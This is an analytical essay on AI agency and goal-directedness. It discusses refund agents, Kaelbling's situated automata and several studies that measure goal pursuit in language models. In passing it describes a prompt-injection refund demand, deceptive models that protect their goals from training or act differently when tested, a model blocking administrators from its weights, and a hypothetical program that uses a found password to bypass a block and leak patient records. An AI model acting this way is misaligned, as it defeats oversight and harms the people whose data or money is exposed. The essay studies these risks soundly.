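Suppose the refund agent has only two tools, one that looks up an order and one that saves a draft reply for a clerk. The model can call them in any order, but the worst outcome is some wasted computing time and a bad draft, which the clerk can delete. Now suppose a five-line script reads a list of approved refunds every night and pays each one by a bank transfer that the firm cannot recall. If someone enters the amounts in pence and the script reads them as pounds, it pays every customer a hundred times too much. The script is far more dangerous than the agent, even though the developer fixed every step and anyone could have read the script beforehand.

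(Tools need judging in combination, however. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that searches the web may each look harmless, but together they could put a customer's private details into a search query.)

This comparison changes the tools as well as the loop. To change only the loop, suppose the workflow and the agent shown earlier have the same payment tool. Anyone who reads the workflow can tell that it pays at most once per message, never more than the price of the order, and never more than £100 without a clerk. They can't tell any of this from the agent's code, because the model might pay twice, or pay before it has looked up the order.

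The agent is also easier to manipulate. OpenAI's guide describes a customer's message telling the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. In the workflow, such a message could at most change the answer to the question about damage, so that the firm logs damage when it should have sent a return label. In the agent's loop, the message becomes part of the history that the model uses to produce every later step. As Foster explains, an agent interprets outside content with the same machinery it uses for instructions, so nothing in its structure separates an observation from a command.

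Foster's remedy is to limit what can happen, whatever the model outputs. He calls the set of world states that people regard as acceptable a safety envelope. An agent satisfies the envelope if every state it could reach, under any policy it might generate, is in that set. Directly checking every policy a language model could generate may be impossible, so Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the model, in a mechanism small enough for people to verify.

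A check inside the payment tool could limit refunds. Let p be the price of an order and t the total already repaid on it. The tool refuses any payment a that would make t + a greater than p. Since t starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it above p, t can't exceed p after any sequence of calls. This proves the limit holds for all 10²⁰ sequences without anyone having to examine them, but it assumes that no other tool can change p or move money. A coding agent such as Codex, which can run commands on a computer, has no short list of actions to check, so its limits have to come from the operating system or from a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the commands can reach.

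Two more designs help separate control over the order of steps from the ability to check what the system will do. In the first, a planner like Remote Agent arranges each refund at run time, using actions whose effects and limits engineers have written down. Nobody fixed the order of steps, but the software can check every plan against the limits before carrying it out. The second changes the refund workflow so that the model supplies the amount and the clerk no longer reviews large payments. The developer still controls the order of steps completely, but nobody can say in advance how much the next message will cost the firm. The altered workflow is more dangerous, so in this pair, at least, the risk depends on what people could check and limit, not on who arranged the steps.

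OpenAI's advice on safeguards is consistent with this. It recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change anything, whether people can reverse the change, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. None of these factors depends on who chose the step. OpenAI also recommends human oversight of payments, large refunds and cancelled orders until confidence in the agent has grown.

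Giving the model control can also reduce harm. If a customer writes that she wants a replacement and not a refund, the workflow refunds her anyway because it has no branch for replacements. An agent might notice the request and ask a clerk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures on how often the two designs go wrong at the same task, but Anthropic warns that an agent's autonomy brings higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors". If each step were right 99% of the time and nothing corrected the mistakes, three steps would all be right about 97% of the time and twenty steps about 82%. But the same calculation applies to a twenty-step workflow, and an agent can sometimes recover by reading the result of a failed call and trying something else.

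The contrast between objects and agents is a matter of engineering style by the test, because a programmer can make either one refuse a request. Letting a model run the loop is also a matter of style when the task is simple enough for a workflow to reproduce the same behaviour. Nobody could write such a workflow for an open-ended task, so the model's control of the next step matters for oversight there. That control makes harm more likely because people cannot examine and correct the behaviour beforehand, but they can remove much of the added risk by enforcing limits outside the model.

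## Whether a goal is represented inside

The refund workflow and the refund agent both exist to settle complaints, but only in the agent's instructions is that purpose written down. One might therefore say that an agent, unlike a program, has its goal inside it.

A goal representation is a part of a system that stands for the outcome sought and affects which actions the system chooses. A comment reading "settle the complaint" in the workflow's code would stand for the outcome, but it would not be a goal representation, because deleting it would not change what the workflow does. The agent's instructions probably are a goal representation, because different instructions would lead to different actions.

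### Five places for a goal

Sometimes the goal exists only in the designer's mind. A payroll program contains no representation of the goal that everyone be paid correctly. It carries out steps that have this result. A computer worm can copy itself to the next machine without any record that spreading is the goal. Changing such a goal means rewriting the program. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, call it static and regard it as "nothing more than a specification", so attributing it to the system is somewhat superfluous.

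A thermostat has a set value, say 20 degrees, and turning the dial changes the goal. Similarly, a user can change a cluster controller's goal by requesting a different number of web servers. But the value is only part of the goal. If a thermostat's wires are crossed, the heating drives the room away from 20 degrees, so nobody can tell what the number is for without knowing the mechanism.

A planner stores its goal in an explicit data structure, so a programmer or user can give the same planner a new goal by replacing one entry. In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings describe an early planner, STRIPS, which compares the effects of possible actions with a description of the desired state. They also describe belief-desire-intention systems, which have separate structures for what the system takes to be true, what it would like to bring about and what it has committed to.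 In one of these, IRMA, a filter keeps only the courses of action that are consistent with the current intentions, and another process chooses among those. A related design, the Procedural Reasoning System, however, represents desires as behaviours of the system and not as descriptions of a goal state.

A language-model agent receives its goal as text. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the instruction, and the customer who demands a $1,000 refund is trying to change it without that access. The planner's code searches for actions that produce whatever its goal entry describes, but no code in the language-model agent ensures that the model's output serves the instruction.

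Finally, a goal may be in a network's learned representations. The game-playing network earned rewards for winning, but nobody programmed that goal into it, and it may or may not contain anything that represents winning. Changing such a goal would require more training, or finding and editing the relevant part of the network.

One system can have goals in several of these places. A language-model agent has the purpose its developers intended, the goals stated in its instructions and any goals that training encoded in its weights, and these can differ.

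### A goal that disappears before the robot runs

In the 1980s, AI researchers usually gave a robot symbolic statements of its goals, and the robot tried to deduce what to do from them while it was running. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, objected that this is often too slow for a machine that has to react continuously. In their alternative, called situated automata, the designer still states the goal in symbols, but a compiler turns the statement into a circuit before the robot runs.

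*Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes the compiler Gapps. The programmer gives it a top-level goal and reduction rules, each of which replaces a goal with a more specific one. For example, a rule might reduce "be at the office" to "turn to face the office" if the robot is facing the wrong way, and otherwise to "move towards it". The compiler applies the rules until only conditions the robot can check and actions it can perform are left. The result is a list of condition-action pairs (c₁, a₁), …, (cₙ, aₙ), and the compiled circuit outputs the action paired with the first true condition.

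Kaelbling gives the example of a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into room 3, and to avoid bothering people. Normally it pushes the block in silence. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position without touching a wall, so it asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing.

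The compiler set this robot's priorities in advance, and the circuit only tests conditions in a fixed order, though an observer might well describe the robot as weighing its goals against one another. Wooldridge and Jennings note that the finished machine contains no symbolic expressions. The method was practical enough that Kaelbling recommended it for writing navigation programs for a real mobile robot at the research institute SRI.

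Whether the circuit still has a goal depends on what it means to have one. Rosenschein (1985) drew a similar contrast for knowledge in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*. On the usual view, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence stating the fact, or sentences from which the fact follows. Rosenschein proposed analysing knowledge instead as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment.

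Kaelbling and Rosenschein make this precise. A part x of a machine carries the information that p, written K(x, p), if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value. If a wire is on only when it is raining, then the wire carries the information that it is raining whenever it is on. They define goals in the same terms:

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

Here N is a fixed top-level goal, which Kaelbling and Rosenschein call Nirvana, so x has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies Nirvana. A circuit can therefore have goals without containing a statement of any of them. The definition is broad, though, because a statement that can never be true implies everything and so counts as a goal of every part of every machine. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge this in a footnote and say they are interested only in non-trivial goals.

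### What remains of the criterion

Kaelbling and Rosenschein also show that a separate goal input is dispensable in their designs. Let i be the robot's current information and g₀ its static goals. A designer may find it easiest to write one module, extract, that works out the current goal, and another, f′, that chooses an action from that goal and the information. But because g₀ never changes, the two modules together depend only on i:

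f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i)

A robot with an explicit current goal therefore behaves the same way as some robot without one. Kaelbling and Rosenschein keep the goal in the design because it makes the designer's work easier, which is similar to Fowler's reason for refactoring. If an internal goal were what made something an agent, two robots that did the same thing in every situation could differ in whether they were agents.

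This equivalence is useful for the test only when someone could build the version without the goal. In one of Kaelbling and Rosenschein's examples, a robot must stack three blocks in a given order within two moves, and the whole plan compiles into five condition-action pairs. Plans that cover every starting situation soon become much larger. Kaelbling thought the plans generated by another researcher's system were too large for practical use. She and Rosenschein suggest adding a run-time planner when there are too many possible states.

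A robot that receives its goal while running may need to represent that goal internally. Suppose someone orders it to go to room 3 or to room 5, and a minute later it is at the same junction with the same sensor readings in either case. If it turns left after one order and right after the other, its internal state must differ between the two cases. That difference stands for the destination and determines the action, so it is a goal representation, even if it is only one bit in a circuit.

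Gapps can handle such orders. Kaelbling gives the robot a standing goal of following orders, with rules that check whether an order is to move, to stop and so on. Compilation removes the standing goal, but the machine still has to store the current order. This method works for a few types of order that the programmer anticipated, whereas a language-model agent can accept almost any order that someone can put into words.

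Situated automata are evidence that a system can pursue a goal flexibly without containing a statement of it. A system whose goal is fixed still differs, however, from one that people can redirect while it runs.

### A language model in a maze

The designer of a compiled robot knows what went into the compiler, but nobody has such a record for a trained network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the behaviour and internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to find out whether it pursued the goal in its prompt. Its task was to move through a grid with walls to a marked square. The prompt contained a text map of the whole grid and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned briefly and then chose one move: up, down,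 left or right.

The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids of each kind and ran the model ten times on each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest paths and calculated the percentage of the model's moves that were optimal. It was 97.3% in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest, and 100% in grids without obstacles and 66.6% in the most maze-like ones.

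A low score in a maze doesn't show that the model had stopped pursuing the goal, because it may have been bad at mazes. Arghal and colleagues therefore reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, which the researchers take as evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. The evidence is weaker if the original grids already had goals in every direction, because a model biased towards moving right, for example, would then do about equally well on average before and after a rotation.

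They also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. It could therefore handle an instrumental goal, one pursued only because it helps to reach another. Then they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

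In a third design, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key, but with about a hundred runs of each, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues used probes to look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. These probes received activations and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted whether the cell was a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal.

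A small neural network used as a probe got about 70% of cells right, and 75.7% in 11×11 grids. A simpler linear probe got only 39.1% in those grids, so the information was there but not in a simple form. The recovered maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring cells and showed the walls poorly. Even in the largest grids, the best guess at either position was off by less than two steps on average.

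After the model had reasoned about its move, the map became harder to recover (accuracy fell from 75% to 60%), while the next move became easier to recover. A second kind of probe, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It did much worse on longer sequences. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Beating random guessing doesn't show much, though, because a probe could also do so by learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

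Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against its own blurred map of the grid, and found that an average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement may be accidental, since two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. Consistent with this, the share was highest in fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%.

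None of this establishes that the model contained a representation of the goal, because it doesn't show that the model's choice of move depended on what the probes had found. Arghal and colleagues tested whether it did by replacing activations with ones from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer at once always changed it. The information that determines the move therefore seems to be spread across the network, and nobody has yet found a part that works like the thermostat's dial.

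The probes also recovered the location of the goal square, which is different from the goal of reaching it. A model instructed to avoid that square would need to represent its location just as well.

Because the best move in their toy world is always known, Arghal and colleagues could measure exactly how far a small model departed from its instructions, and they could add or remove a key while changing nothing else. They showed that a model can complete a task almost every time and still respond to an object that has no bearing on it. Their results don't show how often this happens in larger models or on real work, and they are limited even within grids. When the researchers hid parts of the map, GPT-OSS-20B performed so badly that they left that version of the task for later. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, also kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends.

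### The written goal and the learned one

The instruction in a prompt is one of the network's inputs, and what the network does with it depends on training. Training adjusts the weights according to how well the outputs score, regardless of what produced them. Suppose every maze in training has a locked door that the network needs a key to get through. A network that seeks the exit and one that seeks keys first and then exits would score equally well, so training would not favor either. Their behavior would differ only if someone removed the door, when the second network would still look for a key first.

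*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) systematically examined a long-standing worry that training could produce a system with goals its developers didn't intend. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) cites that paper for an especially dangerous version of the problem, which it calls hypothetical, in which a system deceives its training process to protect its goal from being changed. Such a system would behave well for as long as doing so served its goal, so neither its instructions nor its record in testing would show what it was pursuing.

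The useless key is recent evidence for a much milder version of the problem. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the instruction to take the shortest path conflicted with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. They didn't test this explanation. The attraction to the key may also have come partly from the prompt for these grids, which explained at some length how to pick up keys and open doors, even when there was no door.

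Even if the conjecture is right, an association with keys isn't necessarily a rival goal. If collecting keys were the model's goal, it would presumably have collected them in more than 17% of runs. The keys seem more like a distraction, and the result gives little support to the idea that the model protects a hidden goal. Arghal and colleagues describe the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal. But the result shows that reading the prompt is not enough to predict what a model will do, even when the prompt is short and the task is simple.

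### Whether a readable goal adds danger

Suppose two of Kaelbling's block-pushing robots behave identically, but one looks up its three goals in a list while the other runs a compiled circuit. They behave the same way, so they are equally likely to hit someone. If the programmer mistakenly ranked moving the block above avoiding crashes, anyone who reads the list can see the mistake and correct it by swapping two entries. An engineer who has only the circuit might not discover the mistake until the robot crashes.

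The list doesn't have to be inside the robot. If the programmer kept the file that went into the compiler, she can correct the order there and compile again. A goal can be inspected if a readable statement of it exists somewhere and the behaviour follows from that statement. The Gapps file meets both conditions even though it is outside the machine. A prompt is inside the system and anyone can read it, but the behaviour follows from it only to the extent that training made the system follow prompts.

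A planner can pursue its goal by means nobody foresaw, like the softbot that deleted documents to free disk space. This unpredictability comes from searching for a plan at run time, not from representing the goal explicitly. If nobody could read the goal, the same search would be no safer, and the mistake would be harder to find.

The ability to replace the goal is different, because no rewrite of the program can remove it without changing the program's behaviour. It makes harm more likely when the wrong person can set the goal and less likely when it lets an operator withdraw a bad one, so its effect on safety depends largely on who has access.

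Where a goal could be compiled away, as in the block-pushing robot, storing it explicitly is a design choice that doesn't affect behaviour. A readable goal helps with oversight because it makes mistakes easier to find and correct, which can reduce harm, but only if the system's behaviour follows from that goal. Nobody can yet confirm this by looking inside a language-model agent, so people have to rely largely on testing its behaviour.

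## Testing for goal pursuit from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute goals to a system without looking inside it. An observer can predict what something will do from its material and the laws of nature, or from what its maker designed it to do. The observer can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, asking what it believes and wants, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can't predict its next move from its circuits, but can be fairly sure that it will take an undefended queen.

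Dennett holds that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because it doesn't explain the stone's curved path, which Newton's laws predict without reference to wants. Most systems are less clear cases than a stone or a chess computer, and several groups of researchers have tried to define "helps to predict" precisely enough to test.

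### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system, using only the system's behavior as evidence. A device explanation gives a rule that connects inputs directly to outputs, while an agent explanation specifies a goal and derives the outputs from it.

Each family contains many candidate explanations. Orseau and colleagues give each candidate a starting weight, work out how probable it makes the observed behaviour, and take the weighted average over the family. Call the result M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If both families are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

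P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, device rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. It usually takes a best move but makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

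The results are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means the family predicted the moves better. If two families differ by d, the odds are e^d to 1 in favor of the one with the lower number.

In one trial the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. The device family scored 18.01 and the agent family 37.48, where lower is better. The difference of 19.47 puts the odds that the triangle is a device at about 286 million to 1. Guessing every move at random would have scored 34.7, so assuming that the triangle was pursuing a balloon predicted its moves worse than random guessing.

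In another trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The device family scored 18.16 and the agent family 11.31, a difference of 6.85, so the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. A triangle that took an inefficient route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because a simple rule was even less likely to lead it to such an awkward spot.

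The odds also depend on which explanations the observer allows. In a third trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When agents in the model could not change goals, the agent family scored 92.14, worse than the device family's 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals occasionally, the agent family scored 30.30 for the same moves and easily beat the device family. They accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

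Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact to which one can usefully apply the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They find it much easier to see an agent in the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Described as a device, this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. On this approach, the network counts as an agent whether or not anything inside it represents winning.

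### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a method based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent whose goal is to stop water, because the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The paper adds that the method has little to work with when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because any description of so little behaviour is already short.

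Under their own definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay as it is if someone widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can therefore find the cheese by going the right way without slipping, or by going the wrong way and slipping:

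- going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70;
- going left succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

If the experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse pursuing the cheese will start going left once it has learned of the change. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right will keep going right and find the cheese only 30% of the time. Nobody could have told the two mice apart by watching them before the change.

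The same kind of experiment can reveal what the mouse is after. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, the mouse should also switch direction. But if the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it stops responding, that would show that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

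Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing a thermostat's heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat would keep switching the machine on because the room was cold, and the room would get colder. By their definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

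They judge a policy that no longer changes after reinforcement learning similarly. The frozen policy is generally not an agent by itself, but the policy and its training process together are an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

They therefore disagree with Orseau and colleagues about the game-playing network. Suppose someone reverses the rules of Go so that the player with less territory wins. A frozen network would go on surrounding territory and lose. The assumption that it wants to win predicted its moves very well under the old rules but fails under the new ones, and an observer who had seen only ordinary games would have had no warning.

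### A language model told that the rules have changed

A language model's weights are also fixed while people use it, but it can still respond to new information. Suppose the firm adds a line to the refund agent's instructions saying that the payment tool now takes amounts in pence. For a £45 refund, the agent may well send 4500 instead of 45. The refund workflow, whose code nobody has updated, still sends 45, so the customer receives 45 pence.

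Whether the refund agent meets Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the whole function from histories to actions, the new line is only another input and the policy stays the same. If the policy is how the agent handles refunds under its current instructions, the policy has changed because the effects of an action changed, and the agent meets the definition.

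The second reading is closer to how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told of a change, and they mention ordinary language as an easy way to tell them. It would be odd, then, to disregard a written warning to a model.

But on this reading some thermostats qualify too. Many have a switch for heating or cooling, and flipping it effectively signals that the thermostat's output now has the opposite effect. The two systems differ in the range of changes they can handle. The thermostat's designers provided for one change, whereas nobody had to anticipate the change to pence. The definition is more useful for asking which changes a system adapts to than as a yes-or-no test.

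Adaptation can also be incomplete. In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B usually, but not always, ignored the key once there was no door to open.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

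To score the mouse, they first suppose that it values getting the cheese. They then construct a range of model mice with every possible success rate, each behaving as randomly as its success rate allows. Finally they pick the model mouse that best predicts the real one and ask how much better it does than a coin toss. The best model here also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's choices is

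0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

The figure for a coin toss is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The maximum is higher with more decisions to observe, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the amount of evidence for a goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. By the same reasoning, a thermostat with crossed wires could score as highly as a working one. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such cases a negative score but leave the sign out for simplicity.

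They also address the familiar problem that one can always invent something that a regular device maximises. Any system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the score is informative only if it concerns outcomes alone. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. For the refund agent, one would measure goal-directedness towards settled complaints or the firm's bank balance.

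Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid to a target without falling off a cliff. As the target grew from one square to several along the edges, the best possible policy scored lower on goal-directedness toward it, because more of the other policies would have reached it too.

Calculating the score requires running many policies in the system's environment, which may take far too much computation outside small grids. The score also reflects only the situations that the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish a real goal from one that merely fits the behaviour so far.

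### Ability and effort

A mouse that often misses the cheese may be uninterested, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Let R be the model's average result on a task, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. Then

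GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Suppose a model is asked to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough that its towers could average 18 cm, but they average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly but makes full use of what ability it has would build shorter towers and still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

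- Information Gathering: build the highest possible two-block tower, using measurements that contain random errors and that the model can repeat as often as it likes.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- Plan and Execute: solve the same puzzle and also build the towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
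- Combined Task: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate R*, they tested each model on the parts of a task separately, such as measuring one block or building a specified tower. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: three versions of Gemini from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on two tasks their shortfall was small enough to have been due to chance.

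The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

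The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test where a tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement did not close the gap.

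A model that fell short may still have had goals. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model pursuing those goals would stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its prompt. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

All eight models are now well behind the leading ones, and it seems no one has published a rerun of the block tasks with their successors. More recent studies have examined different problems. The models stacking blocks showed too little goal pursuit, while *Just Do It!?* (2025) is about too much. It tests agents that operate a computer for what it calls blind goal-directedness. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions, then judges whether the agent formed undesired intentions of this kind and whether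 it fully carried them out.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. These results concern which goals a model picks, so they don't show whether newer models put more effort into the goals people give them.

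### Whether the answer depends on the observer

So far, the thermostat has been a borderline case, a non-agent, and an agent when its designers are included. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such disagreement is unavoidable. It defines an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each of these four properties depends on a choice made by the observer, and calls the four choices together a reference frame.

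Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone feeling their way with a stick could count the stick as part of themselves or as part of their surroundings. The same problem arose with the refund agent, and it arises with a policy that gives a different output for each input. Such a policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if the observer looks only at its rule.

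Goals are the hardest of the four to identify. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

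*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) applies a similar criticism to the measures themselves. Its first example is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. A mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random are equally successful there, so the measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives both a score of zero and can't tell them apart. This is a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because there is no evidence in that grid to separate the two mice.

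Their point about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or any food, or it may want to stop another mouse from getting it. All of these goals would lead to the same run. An experimenter can tell some of them apart by swapping the cheese for bread, but there are always finer distinctions that nobody has thought to test.

The measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Two mice after the same cheese don't fit this assumption, because what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do. If one sees the other walk away from where the cheese seems to be, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods that allow for several agents quickly require too much computation.

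Xu and Rivera instead look inside the system, using a classifier trained on a model's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard find this approach unsatisfactory too, because different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They conclude that a score describes how well a model of the system fits, not an objective property of the system. They still accept the measures as tools for suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend observing systems in realistic simulations.

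### Putting something in the way

What a system will do when someone obstructs it matters more for judging danger than whether it is called goal-directed. Observers with different frames of reference can agree about that behavior. A car's speed depends on whether an observer measures it from the roadside or from another car, but both observers will agree on whether the cars collide. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether to count the thermostat's designers as part of the system, but both will predict that if someone installs a cooling machine tonight, the room will be freezing by morning.

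Suppose someone builds a wall across the path of the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, and the triangle has not met a wall in that position before. The device family has no data on this situation, so it gives each of the four moves an equal chance. The agent family predicts that the triangle will take the shortest way around the wall. Anyone can watch what the triangle does next, and the result doesn't depend on the frame. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible principle for choosing between frames.

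Frame-dependence therefore doesn't prevent a prediction about obstruction, but it leaves that prediction less certain than the odds of 940 to 1 might suggest. Those odds compare two families of explanation on an open path. They don't account for explanations outside both families, such as that the triangle goes towards magenta things only while nothing is in the way. The experimenter has to build the wall to test that possibility.

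Someone who tries to stop a capable system is in the position of the second of the two mice, because the system may respond to what it expects that person to do. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to prevent people from gaining administrator access to the server where its weights are stored. Such a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, and the test would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. This problem affects the simulations that Rajcic and Søgaard recommend as much as the scores they criticise. They admit that a simulation is informative only if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the system, and that these conditions keep changing.

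### Whether goal pursuit adds danger

Goal-directedness in this sense is a pattern in what a system does, so two programs that behave identically in every situation are equally goal-directed, however their code is written. The only exception is when the definition also includes the designers or the training process, which are not part of the software.

Suppose two programs have the same abilities and permissions and differ only in goal pursuit. Both have to copy a hospital's files to an outside server by midnight, but the server refuses the connection. The first program records an error and stops. The second tries other servers, finds an administrator's password in a settings file, and uses it to remove the block. This completes the backup if the block was a fault. But if an administrator had put it there because the files contained patients' records, the program has leaked them and may also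 bypass the next attempt to stop it.

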